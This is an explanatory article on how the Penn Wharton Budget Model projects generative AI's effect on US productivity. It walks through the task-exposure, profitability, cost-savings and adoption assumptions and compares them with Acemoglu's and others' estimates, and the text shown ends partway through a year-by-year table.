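# How the Penn Wharton Budget Model projects generative AI's effect on productivity: methods and assumptions

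## What the projection says and the formula behind it

The Penn Wharton Budget Model (PWBM), founded in 2016, is a research group at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School that estimates how policies and economic trends affect the US federal budget and the wider economy. The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, counts it among the most influential budget modelers outside government. PWBM's September 2025 study, *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, projects how much generative AI would add to US productivity over the next fifty years. Generative AI means tools, such as large language models, that produce text, code or images on request. Alexander Arnon, who is PWBM's director of policy analysis according to the school's own publication, Knowledge at Wharton, wrote the study. Kent Smetters, PWBM's faculty director, directed it, and Vidisha Chowdhury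 assisted with the research. Arnon uses "AI" as shorthand, but a footnote limits the analysis to generative AI, which excludes industrial robots and self-driving vehicles.

The central estimate is that productivity and GDP will be 1.5% higher by 2035 than they would have been without generative AI, nearly 3% higher by 2055 and 3.7% higher by 2075. In a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the US economy in 2025, 1.5% is $450 billion of extra output a year. Arnon estimates that AI's contribution to annual productivity growth is 0.01 percentage points (pp) in 2025, 0.09pp in 2027 and 0.18pp in 2030, and peaks at about 0.2pp in 2032. It then falls to about 0.1pp by the end of the 2030s and eventually to a lasting boost of just under 0.04pp, which comes from the economy shifting toward faster-growing industries. In what Arnon calls a "very preliminary" analysis, PWBM also estimates that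 AI could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over 2026 to 2035.

Arnon describes the result as "material but not transformative". Smetters said "It's not electricity, it's not refrigeration" on a Wharton podcast quoted by Knowledge at Wharton.

PWBM promised to update the projection as more data came in, but no revised estimate seems to have appeared. In a June 2026 PWBM brief, *When Does Federal Debt Reach Unsustainable Levels?*, Smetters and He (2026) list AI in their key findings only as a possible bubble whose bursting would make government debt harder to carry. One sign of further work is that PWBM's *Authors* page describes economist Gabriel Marín Muñoz as working to build task-based frameworks, the kind of model behind the AI projection, into the group's larger models of the economy.

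### Productivity, levels and growth rates

"Productivity" here means total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labor and capital. It rises when the same workers produce more with the same equipment. Economists usually measure TFP growth as the output growth left after subtracting the contributions of labor and capital. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, hours worked by 1% and the capital stock by 2%, and labor earns 60% of national income and capital 40%. The extra inputs account for 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 2% = 1.4 percentage points of output growth, and the other 1.6 points are TFP growth. Labor productivity, the more familiar measure, is output per hour of work, and it can rise just because firms buy more machines.

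PWBM gives the same percentage increases for TFP and GDP, which is correct if AI doesn't change the amounts of labor and capital. In a standard growth model, however, higher TFP raises the return on investment, so the capital stock grows. With labor earning 60% of income, a 1.5% rise in TFP would eventually raise GDP by about 1.5 ÷ 0.6 = 2.5%. PWBM has models that include this kind of response. Smetters and He, for example, used one in which households decide how much to work and save, and government debt competes with private capital for their savings. The method Arnon sets out for AI is much simpler. It multiplies five numbers and doesn't model saving or investment, so its GDP figures are best taken as only the direct effect of higher productivity.

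To interpret the headline numbers, readers need to distinguish a level effect, which makes the economy permanently larger, from a growth effect, which makes it grow permanently faster. Even a small growth effect eventually exceeds any fixed level effect. In an economy that grows by 1.0% a year, if a new technology raises output by 3% and growth then returns to 1.0%, the economy will be 3% larger than it would otherwise have been, both ten years and a hundred years later. If the technology instead permanently raises growth to 1.1%, the economy will be only 1% larger after ten years, but 3% larger after thirty and about 10% larger after a hundred.

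PWBM's projection is mostly a level effect, with a small growth effect. The projected gain rises from nearly 3% in 2055 to 3.7% in 2075, or between 0.03pp and 0.04pp a year. That is about the size of the lasting boost to growth, so almost nothing else is adding to the total by then.

### Hulten's theorem

To get from AI's effect on particular pieces of work to its effect on the whole economy, PWBM relies on a result that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. Hulten's theorem holds that a small productivity gain in one activity raises aggregate productivity by that gain times the activity's share of GDP. With several activities, the contributions add up:

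> Percentage change in TFP ≈ s₁ × g₁ + s₂ × g₂ + … + sₙ × gₙ

Here s is an activity's share of GDP and g is the percentage by which its productivity rises, which for small changes equals the percentage by which its unit cost falls. If payroll processing makes up 2% of GDP and a new tool cuts its cost by 10%, aggregate TFP rises by 0.02 × 10% = 0.2%. (Where industries buy from one another, the proper weight is an activity's sales divided by GDP. When each activity is a task that adds its own piece of GDP, plain shares will do.)

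Nothing else about payroll processing matters, such as how central it is or how many other firms depend on it. This follows from how prices are set in a competitive economy, where an employer pays a worker about what the worker could produce elsewhere. A firm that saves $1 million on payroll clerks therefore frees labor that can produce about $1 million of something else, and GDP rises by that amount. Workers then change jobs and customers change what they buy. But if resources were already in their best use, moving a few of them changes GDP very little, so the direct saving is the whole effect to a first approximation.

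The argument depends on both conditions. Where firms have market power, or where displaced workers stay unemployed, a firm's savings are no longer a good measure of the economy's gain. Where the cost reduction is large, the activity's share of GDP changes along the way, so the starting share becomes a poor weight. For example, if an activity makes up 10% of GDP and its cost falls by 25%, the theorem's shortcut gives a gain of 2.5%. The exact gain is 2.7% if buyers find it hard to substitute the cheaper activity for other things (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), and 3.3% if they find it easy (an elasticity of 2). If the cost falls by 90% instead, the shortcut gives 9%, while the exact gain is 15% with the lower elasticity and 90% with the higher one. PWBM assumes that AI saves between 25% and 40% of labor costs on the tasks where firms use it, and for savings of that size the shortcut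 introduces little error.

### Acemoglu's formula

The MIT economist and Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu applied this reasoning to AI in a paper that first circulated in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, treats production as a large collection of tasks. AI can take over a task from workers, or it can help the workers who go on doing it. For aggregate productivity the difference does not matter, since either way the task becomes cheaper. As long as AI works through cost savings of this kind, Hulten's theorem reduces to a product of two numbers:

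> TFP gain = GDP share of affected tasks × average cost savings on those tasks

Neither number is directly observable, so Acemoglu calculates each from two others. The share of affected tasks is the share of GDP exposed to AI (work that AI could perform, whether or not anyone uses it for that) times the fraction of exposed work that would be profitable to hand over to AI. The cost savings on a task are the labor savings measured in the available experiments times labor's share of the task's cost, because labor is only part of that cost.

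The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator that compares forecasts of this type, lists the values that Acemoglu used. AI exposes 20% of GDP, and 23% of the exposed work is profitable to automate, so the affected share is 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of GDP. AI saves 27% of labor costs, and labor accounts for 53.5% of the value of exposed tasks, so the saving on the whole task is 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4%. Putting these together:

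> 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066, or about 0.66% over ten years

That is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu treats it as an upper limit and argues that the true figure is probably below 0.53%. He argues that the early experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn because they have a clear measure of success. Many of the remaining tasks depend heavily on context and have no objective outcome to learn from, so savings on them should be smaller. Arnon does not reduce the savings for these tasks and assumes that savings will grow as the technology improves.

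Because the formula multiplies its inputs, moderate disagreements about each one compound into very large disagreements about the result. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 with an exposed share three times Acemoglu's, a profitable share about twice his and cost savings one and a half times his. As the MIT Stone Center shows, they arrived at a TFP gain of 6.8% over ten years, about ten times Acemoglu's. The calculator also includes a 2026 paper by Anton Korinek and colleagues, which uses a similar formula but defines some of the terms differently. Its three scenarios give gains of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4% over six years. The case for any one forecast therefore seems to rest on the evidence for its inputs.

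### PWBM's five factors

Arnon keeps Acemoglu's four inputs and adds the adoption rate:

> Percentage change in TFP = exposed share of GDP × profitable share × labor cost savings × labor's share of income from exposed tasks × adoption rate

The adoption rate is the fraction of profitably automatable work on which AI is already in use. For example, if AI could perform 100 tasks in an office and using it would be profitable for 23 of them, the profitable share is 23%. If the office so far uses AI on 10 of those 23, its adoption rate is about 43%. Arnon uses "automation" for both tools that replace workers and tools that make them more efficient.

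Adding this factor lets the formula project gains year by year. Acemoglu's formula gives the total gain for a decade, but not how it accrues within the decade or what happens afterward. In PWBM's version, the level of TFP rises as adoption rises, and the contribution to growth in any year is the change in that level from the year before. For example, if full adoption would raise TFP by 2%, a year in which adoption goes from 30% to 40% adds 0.2pp to growth, and a year in which adoption stays flat adds nothing.

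PWBM also lets some of the other inputs change. The table sets its values beside those of the two earlier forecasts.

| Factor | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | PWBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 40%, rising |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% | 23%, rising |
| Labor cost savings | 27% | 40% | 25%, rising to 40% |
| Labor's share of income from exposed tasks | 53.5% | 57% | Not published |
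| Adoption rate | No separate term | No separate term | Rises along a curve based on earlier technologies |
| TFP gain | 0.66% over ten years | 6.8% over ten years | 1.5% by 2035, 3.7% by 2075 |

PWBM's starting values differ from Acemoglu's mainly in exposure, where Arnon interprets the same underlying data differently. The profitable share is identical, and the labor savings are slightly lower. PWBM has not published its labor share, so this illustration uses Acemoglu's 53.5% and assumes 100% adoption. Doubling the exposed share from 20% to 40% doubles Acemoglu's result to 1.33%, and then lowering the labor savings from 27% to 25% reduces it to 1.23%.

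So even with every profitable use of AI in place, the starting values give less than the 1.5% that PWBM projects for 2035, when adoption will still be incomplete. The rest has to come from growth in the inputs. Arnon expects the affected share of GDP to rise from just under 10% to around 15% over two decades, and labor cost savings to reach 40% over a longer period. With those later values, the same illustration gives 0.15 × 0.40 × 0.535 = 3.2%, close to the published figure for 2055. Well over half of the long-run gain therefore depends on AI becoming more useful than it was in 2025, and on the work it suits making up a larger share of the economy than it did then.

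## Estimating how much of the economy AI can affect

The first two factors in PWBM's formula determine the affected share of GDP. The exposed share of 40% comes from ratings of thousands of work tasks. The profitable share of 23% comes from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images), which PWBM applies to generative AI.

### Rating the tasks

The ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They started from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations, and considered whether access to a large language model would at least halve the time each task takes, with no loss of quality. E0 means that it would not, as with anything that requires hands or walking. E1 means that the model alone, through an interface like ChatGPT, would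 be enough, as with summarizing a document of moderate length. E2 means that the time saving would require extra software built on the model, for example to search a company's own records.

People and an early version of GPT-4 both applied these labels. Eloundou and colleagues labeled the activities that plainly involve physical work, and contractors who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models labeled the others. The people mostly rated broad work activities, which the authors then matched to tasks, while GPT-4 rated each task directly. The people and GPT-4 chose the same label out of the three 65.6% of the time, and they agreed on whether a task was exposed at all 82.1% of the time. Eloundou and colleagues warn that the human raters knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations, so the raters may have misjudged work they had never done.

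PWBM uses a scale from T0 to T4 instead of the E labels. The scale sorts tasks by how much of each task AI could complete at high quality: none (T0), up to 50% (T1), 50–90% (T2), 90–99% (T3) or all (T4). It does not appear in the 2023 paper. Arnon cites the study's supplementary materials for it and says in a footnote that the exact bounds of the categories are unclear. He does not state whether people or GPT-4 assigned the T categories.

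The two scales can rank the same tasks differently. If ChatGPT could do 60% of one task and all of another, both might be E1, but the first would be T2 and the second T4. E2 also doesn't mean less automation than E1. The authors give booking a table at a restaurant as an example of E2 because a language model would need a link to reservation software, but with that link it could presumably do the whole job.

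### From task ratings to 40% of labor income

Arnon counts T0 and T1 tasks as not exposed. He gives each of the other categories a weight near the middle of its range: 0.70 for T2, 0.95 for T3 and 1 for T4. He then averages the weights of all the tasks in each of 784 occupations. An occupation with four tasks, one in each category from T0 to T3, would be (0 + 0 + 0.70 + 0.95) ÷ 4 = 41% exposed. He weights each occupation by the total wages its workers earned from 2021 to 2024, using several years because annual wages fluctuate.

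Averaging over tasks gives a monthly task the same weight as one that fills most of the day. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that this produces some odd results, such as barbers looking fairly exposed to AI. But when they weighted tasks by O*NET's importance scores, their overall findings hardly changed.

Office and administrative support is the most exposed group of occupations in PWBM's results, at 75.5%, followed by business and financial operations at 68.4% and computer and mathematical occupations at 62.6%. Exposure is 23.1% for healthcare practitioners, 8.9% for construction workers and 2.6% for building cleaners. Exposure generally rises with pay until around the 80th to 90th percentile of wages, where AI could do about half of the work. It then falls sharply among the best-paid occupations, which include executives, athletes and medical specialists.

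Arnon estimates that 42% of jobs are exposed, meaning that AI could do at least half of the work in them, and that 40% of labor income is exposed. The 42% is a share of whole jobs, while the 40% is a share of income that includes only the pay for the exposed part of each job. Suppose an office has a clerk who earns $40,000 and whose work is 60% exposed, and a manager who earns $160,000 and whose work is 30% exposed. Half of the jobs are exposed, because only the clerk's meets the threshold, but the exposed income is $24,000 + $48,000 = $72,000, or 36% of the payroll. PWBM's formula uses only the 40% figure.

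The 42% may be a share of work rather than of jobs. Arnon reports that AI could do 90–99% of the work in more than a quarter of US employment. It seems unlikely that so many people hold jobs that exposed to AI when even office support jobs average 75.5%. A share above a quarter would make more sense if he split each job's employment among its tasks.

Smetters described the result more loosely in the Concord Coalition's *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He said up to three-quarters of office work is "going to be replaceable, essentially, by AI" and added, "let's call it 40 percent of the economy". But PWBM's definition of automation includes tools that only make workers faster, and PWBM expects firms to find AI worth using on less than a quarter of the exposed work at first.

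### Why Acemoglu's figure is half as large

Acemoglu used the same ratings and arrived at 20%. The difference comes from scores that Eloundou and colleagues gave the T categories to make them easier to compare with other measures. The scores rise in steps of 0.25, so T2 gets 0.5 although it covers tasks that are 50–90% automatable. According to Arnon, Acemoglu read the scores as percentages, so he took T2 to mean that AI can do exactly half of a task. He left T2 out because he counted only tasks above one half. He also gave T3 a weight of 0.75, while PWBM gives it 0.95.

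The table shows four ways to weight the categories. The ten-task example has three T0 tasks, two T1, three T2 and two T3, all paying the same wages.

| Weights used | T0 | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | Exposure in the ten-task example | Exposure in the US economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou's scores | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 35% | 38% |
| Acemoglu | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 15% | 20% |
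| PWBM | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1 | 40% | 40% |
| PWBM expanded | 0 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1 | 45% | 48% |

PWBM's figure for the example is (3 × 0.70 + 2 × 0.95) ÷ 10 = 40%, and Acemoglu's is (2 × 0.75) ÷ 10 = 15%. Acemoglu's omission of T2 accounts for 21 of the 25 percentage points between them, and his lower weight on T3 accounts for the other 4.

PWBM's reading fits the definitions better, because under them AI could do at least half of a T2 task. Arnon also points out that using Eloundou's scores directly as weights gives 38%, nearly the same as his 40%. This supports his estimate less than it seems to, because the two totals agree partly by accident. The scores give T2 and T3 less weight than PWBM does, but including T1 offsets this.

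Adding T1 tasks to PWBM's own weights raises exposure to 48% and the 2075 productivity gain from 3.7% to 4.4%. Both rise by about a fifth because the formula multiplies its inputs. Using Acemoglu's exposure estimate of 20% would therefore reduce the 2075 gain proportionally, to roughly 1.9%.

### The profitable share

Even where AI could do a task, it may be cheaper to keep paying a person. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues tried to measure how often this is true. They identified 414 tasks in US businesses that computer vision could perform, such as checking products for defects, and surveyed people who knew the tasks about how accurately a worker must do them. They then estimated what it would cost a firm to build a system of that accuracy and run it for five years, and compared this with the wages the firm would save. Engineering alone would cost $1.765 million up front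 and about $243,000 a year in maintenance.

Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a small bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 and spend 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera system that took over the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost. Adding up such comparisons across the economy, they found that firms would profit from automating tasks that account for only 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks. Changing one cost assumption at a time raised this share to no more than 33%. Even with free data, free computing and only a small engineering team, the share was 49%.

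These figures are based on the assumption that each firm builds its own system. If one system could do a given task for the whole economy, the profitable share would be 88%. Svanberg and colleagues doubt that this will happen soon, because a system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound images, and because it's expensive to persuade thousands of firms to sign up to one platform.

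Generative AI already works more like the shared system. A law firm that wants help with contracts can subscribe to an existing language model instead of spending $1.765 million on one of its own. Svanberg and colleagues still expect their economic model to apply to language models. They accept that language skills carry over between settings better than visual ones do and that firms have plenty of text to train on. But they argue that many uses would still require fine-tuning, or further training on examples from a particular job, for the model to learn things like the details of a company's products. They leave open what fraction of language tasks wouldn't need fine-tuning, which is close to the number PWBM needs.

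PWBM also uses the 23% for a somewhat different purpose. Svanberg and colleagues calculated how much automation was profitable at the costs of the time, and considered only systems that replace a worker on a task. Arnon assumes that firms will "eventually" automate 23% of exposed tasks, although he expects the profitable share to rise, and he includes tools that assist workers. A tool that saves a worker a few hours a month can pay for itself if the subscription is cheap, even when a system that replaces the worker on a task would not.

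Several of the same researchers have since modeled partial automation in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026). In their model, firms choose how accurate a vision system to build and leave the rest of the task to workers. Each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so it often pays to stop well short of full automation. They found that when each firm builds its own systems, it is worthwhile to automate work that accounts for 10.8% of the wages for vision tasks, and more than three-quarters of that comes from partial automation. The 10.8% figure rises to 96.7% when firms in the same narrowly defined industry share a system.

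The next table multiplies each result by PWBM's 40% exposure. It is only an illustration because all the profitable shares are for computer vision.

| Who shares one system | Source | Profitable share | Affected share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | Li and colleagues | 10.8% | 4.3% |
| One firm | Svanberg and colleagues | 23% | 9.2% |
| One industry group | Li and colleagues | 96.7% | 38.7% |
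| Whole economy | Svanberg and colleagues | 88% | 35.2% |
| Whole economy | Li and colleagues | 99.6% | 39.8% |

The right figure for language models is probably between the two extremes. Firms share the cost of developing the model, but each still has to connect it to its own data, check its output and reorganize work around it. So 23% seems low to me as a long-run value, though neither study measures those costs for language models.

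### From 9.2% to 15%

PWBM's starting values give an affected share of 0.40 × 0.23 = 9.2%. Arnon projects that this share will rise to about 15% because exposed sectors will grow faster than others and AI will become profitable for more tasks. He does not publish how much each factor contributes.

Some arithmetic suggests that most of the increase would have to come from a rise in the profitable share. If exposure stayed at 40%, that share would have to rise from 23% to 37.5%. If exposure rose to 45%, the profitable share would still have to reach 33%. Raising exposure by even five points would take a large economic change, equivalent to moving a tenth of all wages from production work, which is 14.4% exposed, to computer and mathematical work, which is 62.6% exposed.

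The growth of exposed sectors is uncertain. Eloundou and colleagues found little relationship between an industry's exposure and its productivity growth since 2012, so if exposed industries outgrow the rest, the cause may have to be rising demand for what they sell.

### Ratings from 2023 and AI in 2026

The ratings describe what a model from early 2023 could do, as the AI company Cohere (2026) points out. In Arnon's account, exposure rises only because exposed sectors grow. Better AI makes it profitable to use AI for more tasks and saves more on each, but it never moves a task into a higher T category.

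*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT, 2026) is the most extensive newer test. It had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based O*NET tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models produced work that was usable without edits about 60% of the time in mid-2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. Success rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, and at that pace they would reach around 80% by late 2026. They rose on both short and long tasks.

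These success rates don't translate directly into T categories, because a 70% chance of doing a task acceptably is different from doing 70% of it. Mertens and colleagues also tested only tasks where GPT-4 had predicted a time saving of at least 10%, so their results can't show whether AI can now do work that the 2023 ratings ruled out. But the improvement is broad enough that many tasks probably belong in a higher category than they did in 2023.

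The tasks in T1, which PWBM counts as zero, matter most here. Including them at a weight of 0.25 raised exposure by 8 points, so they must account for about 8 ÷ 0.25 = 32% of labor income. If a quarter of them crossed the 50% threshold into T2, exposure would rise from 40% to about 46%. If all of them did, it would rise to about 62%. Moving a task from T3 to T4 adds very little, because PWBM already gives T3 a weight of 0.95.

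The ratings are more stable when repeated with a newer model, at least for physical work. Mandel and D'Elia (2026), in *Supplementary Materials for Productivity gains of artificial intelligence outweigh energy costs*, compared GPT-5's ratings on the E scale with GPT-4's original ones. The two matched for 73% of all tasks. They matched for 94% of the tasks that GPT-4 had labeled E0 (not exposed), but for only 52% of E1 tasks and 57% of E2 tasks. Most of the disagreement was over tasks that GPT-4 had already rated as exposed.

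Some new measures of exposure already account for cost. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) rates tasks from 0 to 3, and a task gets a high rating only if cost, reliability and local conditions would let firms shift work away from people. A task gets a 1 if a tool would help workers without reducing the labor the task needs. Multiplying ratings like these by PWBM's profitable share of 23% would count the cost barrier twice.

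### Labor income as a stand-in for GDP

PWBM measures exposure as a share of labor income and, following Acemoglu, assumes that the exposed share of GDP is the same. This holds only if exposed and unexposed work have the same mix of labor and capital. Suppose offices and factories each pay $100 in wages, and 60% of office work and 20% of factory work is exposed. Then 40% of labor income is exposed. But if offices produce $150 of GDP and factories, with their expensive machinery, produce $250, the exposed share of GDP is (0.60 × $150 + 0.20 × $250) ÷ $400 = 35%.

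This may bias the final result, depending on a later factor in the formula, labor's share of income from exposed tasks. In the example, exposed wages are $80, or 20% of GDP. Multiplying the 40% by labor's 50% share of income in the whole economy gives the correct 20%, but multiplying it by labor's 57% share of income from the exposed work alone gives 23%, which overstates the savings. PWBM hasn't published its value for this factor, so outsiders can't tell the size or direction of any error.

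## Estimating cost savings and the speed of adoption

PWBM's affected share of GDP shows where firms might use AI, but not how much they would save or when. Arnon estimates the savings from seven studies of AI at work and the timing from the spread of earlier technologies such as the personal computer.

### The seven studies behind the 25%

Arnon assumes that firms save roughly 25% of labor costs on the tasks where they use current AI tools. He gives the range of results from the seven studies as about 10% to 55%. The last column of the table is a conversion made for this reference, not part of PWBM's work.

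| Task | Result with AI | Implied labor cost savings |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 14% more issues resolved per hour | 12% |
| Job interviews | 18% more applicants started the job, 17% more stayed a month | Not measured |
| Professional writing | 40% less time, 18% higher quality | 40% |
| Programming a web server | 56% less time | 56% |
| Software development | 26% more tasks completed | 21% |
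| Writing a resume | 8% higher chance of getting hired | Not measured |
| Management consulting | 12% more tasks completed, 25% faster | 11% to 25% |

The conversion matters because a percentage rise in output per hour is always larger than the percentage cost saving it brings. If a support agent resolves 114 issues in the time that 100 used to take, each issue costs 100 ÷ 114 = 88% as much as before, a saving of 12%. A reduction in time needs no conversion, so a report that takes a writer 40% less time costs 40% less. Expressed as output per hour, that would be a gain of 67%.

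Arnon describes the writing and programming results as increases in "speed", which could mean either measure, but the original papers show that both are reductions in time. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals short assignments such as press releases. Those with access to ChatGPT finished 11 minutes sooner than the others, who took 27 minutes on average. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server. The average time was 71 minutes with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and 161 minutes without it. Only 70 of the programmers finished, and the confidence interval for the reduction in time ran from 21% to 89%.

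The two hiring studies don't measure labor costs. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to interviews with a person or an AI voice agent, with human recruiters making the hiring decisions. AI interviews led to 18% more job starts and 17% more people staying at least a month (Arnon's table swaps the two figures). The labor saving would be the recruiters' interviewing time, which neither percentage measures.

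The resume study, which Arnon lists under the name Wiles, is *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023). It tested a tool that corrected spelling and grammar and suggested clearer wording. The experiment ran in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The 8% is the improvement in a jobseeker's chances of being hired, and some of it may have come at the expense of other applicants.

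Arnon doesn't explain how he averaged such different results. A simple average of the first figure he lists for each study is 24.7%, so he may have treated them all as savings. Leaving out the hiring studies and converting the rest to savings gives 28% to 31%, depending on which consulting result is used. Without the web server experiment, the average falls to between 21% and 24%. So 25% is a reasonable summary of these studies, though partly by luck. Acemoglu's 27% rests on even fewer studies. Coupé and Wu (2025) point out in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* that it averages only the writing and customer support results.

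Arnon then assumes that savings will grow from 25% to 40% "over the coming decades". He doesn't explain how he arrived at 40% or when savings will reach it, although this increase alone makes the long-run gain 1.6 times as large. At 40%, AI would save as much on the average affected task as ChatGPT saved on short writing assignments in early 2023.

That could happen sooner than Arnon expects. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) report in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note, that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate has been doubling every several months. They caution that this trend measures technical ability, and that firms also face the often high cost of connecting AI to their own systems.

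### What later studies found

Noy and Zhang, like Acemoglu, doubt that the savings in the early experiments will fully carry over to other work. They expected somewhat smaller direct effects in real jobs because their assignments required no knowledge of a particular company and little factual precision.

The customer support study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), was more realistic because it followed 5,179 agents at work. But most of the gain went to novice and low-skilled agents, who resolved 34% more issues per hour, while experienced agents barely improved. PWBM's formula weights work by wages, and experienced workers usually earn more, so the saving per dollar of wages was probably below 12%. The 2025 journal version raises the average gain from 14% to 15%.

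The web server result now looks unusually high for programming. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a randomized trial inside a large company, found that developers worked about 21% faster with AI. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that every study that extended the web server experiment to a broader group of developers found a smaller effect.

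Coupé and Wu combined 1,161 estimates from 41 studies across many kinds of work. The simple average productivity gain was 26%, close to PWBM's 25%, but the median was only 15%. The average fell to 17% when they gave more weight to precise estimates and accounted for several estimates coming from the same study.

They also checked for publication bias, which arises when researchers are less likely to publish weak or insignificant results. One standard correction cut the average to 7.4%, while another left it at 17%, the figure they prefer. A 17% rise in output per hour is a labor saving of about 14%. This conversion is rough because some of the studies measured quality or time instead. Most of the evidence comes from studies of tools now several generations old, so 14% may be too low for current AI.

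Saving time on a task raises GDP only if the freed time goes to something useful. Suppose AI lets a team's programmers write 14 features a week instead of 10, but the colleagues who test the software can still handle only 10. The firm releases no more software than before, and it saves no money unless it cuts the programmers' paid hours or moves some of them to testing or other useful work. Under PWBM's formula, this would still count as a 29% saving on the programming.

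There are signs of this in practice. Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Producing More Software. Why Isn't It Being Used?* (2026) reports that Leon Musolff, a Wharton economist, found large productivity gains from AI coding tools. Much of the gain disappeared before it turned into finished software, because people later in the process couldn't keep up. Similarly, in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, applicants got interviews sooner with AI, but recruiters still had to review the conversations. Among remote applicants who went on to start the job, the median time from interview to offer decision was 6.7 days with AI and 2.6 days without it.

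In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at US firms and also found that measured productivity gains were smaller than perceived ones. The gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, whereas PWBM's formula includes only cost savings.

### The adoption curve

Arnon bases his estimate of the speed of adoption on four earlier technologies, counting the years from each one's first major mass-market product. He starts the count for PCs with the IBM PC in 1981, for the internet with Netscape's web browser in 1995, for cloud computing with Amazon's S3 storage service in 2006 and for smartphones with the iPhone in 2007. For generative AI, he starts with ChatGPT in 2022.

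The Penn Wharton Budget Model finds that workplace adoption of the four technologies followed a very consistent pattern, reaching 40% to 50% of workers by the end of the first decade and then growing much more slowly. It extends this shared pattern to 35 years after launch, which for AI means 2057. It assumes that firms will have almost fully incorporated AI into production within about 15 years, by around 2040, and that adoption will rise slowly after that.

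The four curves are not fully comparable because they measure adoption differently. For PCs and the internet, Arnon uses the share of workers who said they used the technology at work. For cloud computing, he counts everyone employed at a firm that uses it, including people who don't use it themselves. For smartphones, he counts a whole industry as an adopter once 2% of its job postings mention them, and he had no outside data on smartphone use at work to check this against.

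The curves also level off well below 100%, because many jobs never required a PC. PWBM's adoption rate covers only work that AI can do profitably, so Arnon presumably rescales the curves to treat their plateau as full adoption, though he doesn't describe this step.

The starting data for AI come from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of US households, in which 26.4% of workers reported using generative AI at work in the second half of 2024. That was somewhat more than earlier technologies had reached at the same age. By November 2025 the figure was about 41%, according to TechInformed, a technology news site. AI had reached this level of use in three years, while earlier technologies took about a decade.

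Other surveys give very different numbers. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026) cites Census Bureau data showing that about 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. TechInformed reports an Atlanta Fed estimate that 78% of the labor force works at firms that have adopted it. The figures differ partly because large firms are more likely to use AI, but each counts only once in a survey of firms.

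### Workers who use AI and work done with AI

None of these surveys measures the adoption rate in PWBM's formula, which is the share of profitably automatable work that is done with AI, not the share of workers who use it. Suppose ten office workers each have ten hours of such work a week. If four of them use AI for two hours each, 40% of the workers use AI, but the adoption rate is only 8%. Baslandze and colleagues describe adoption by US firms as widespread but shallow, which suggests that the gap between the two shares is also large in practice.

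PWBM's projection implies that the two measures differ widely. With today's inputs, the formula gives a TFP gain of about 1.2% at full adoption. If the adoption rate had risen from 26% to 41% between late 2024 and November 2025, AI would have added 0.15 × 1.2% = 0.18 percentage points to growth. Arnon projects 0.01 percentage points for 2025, which corresponds to a rise in adoption of less than one percentage point. He explains that most businesses have yet to deploy AI tools and gain experience with them.

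Arnon seems to use the surveys for the shape of the adoption curve but to start it from a much lower level, which he has not published. The rapid growth in users since 2024 is therefore weak evidence that his timeline is too slow. A better test would be to measure how many hours of work people do with AI and how much time they save.

### Putting the estimate together

The next table is illustrative and combines the affected share of GDP with different savings at full adoption. It again uses Acemoglu's labor share of 53.5%. The 14% row uses the saving implied by Coupé and Wu's preferred estimate.

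| Labor cost savings | TFP gain with 9.2% of GDP affected | TFP gain with 15% of GDP affected |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 25% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

The larger affected share and the larger savings contribute about equally to the increase from 1.2% to 3.2%, since either alone would raise the gain to 2.0%. If savings stayed at 14%, the gain would be only 1.1% even with the larger affected share, less than PWBM projects for 2035.

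Arnon gives AI's contribution to growth for only some years. In the table below, the figures for the other years assume steady changes between the published figures, with a decline after 2032 as fewer profitable uses remain.

| Year | Contribution to TFP growth (pp) | Basis | Total gain since the start of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.01 | PWBM | 0.01% |
| 2026 | 0.05 | Filled in | 0.06% |
| 2027 | 0.09 | PWBM | 0.15% |
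| 2028 | 0.12 | Filled in | 0.27% |
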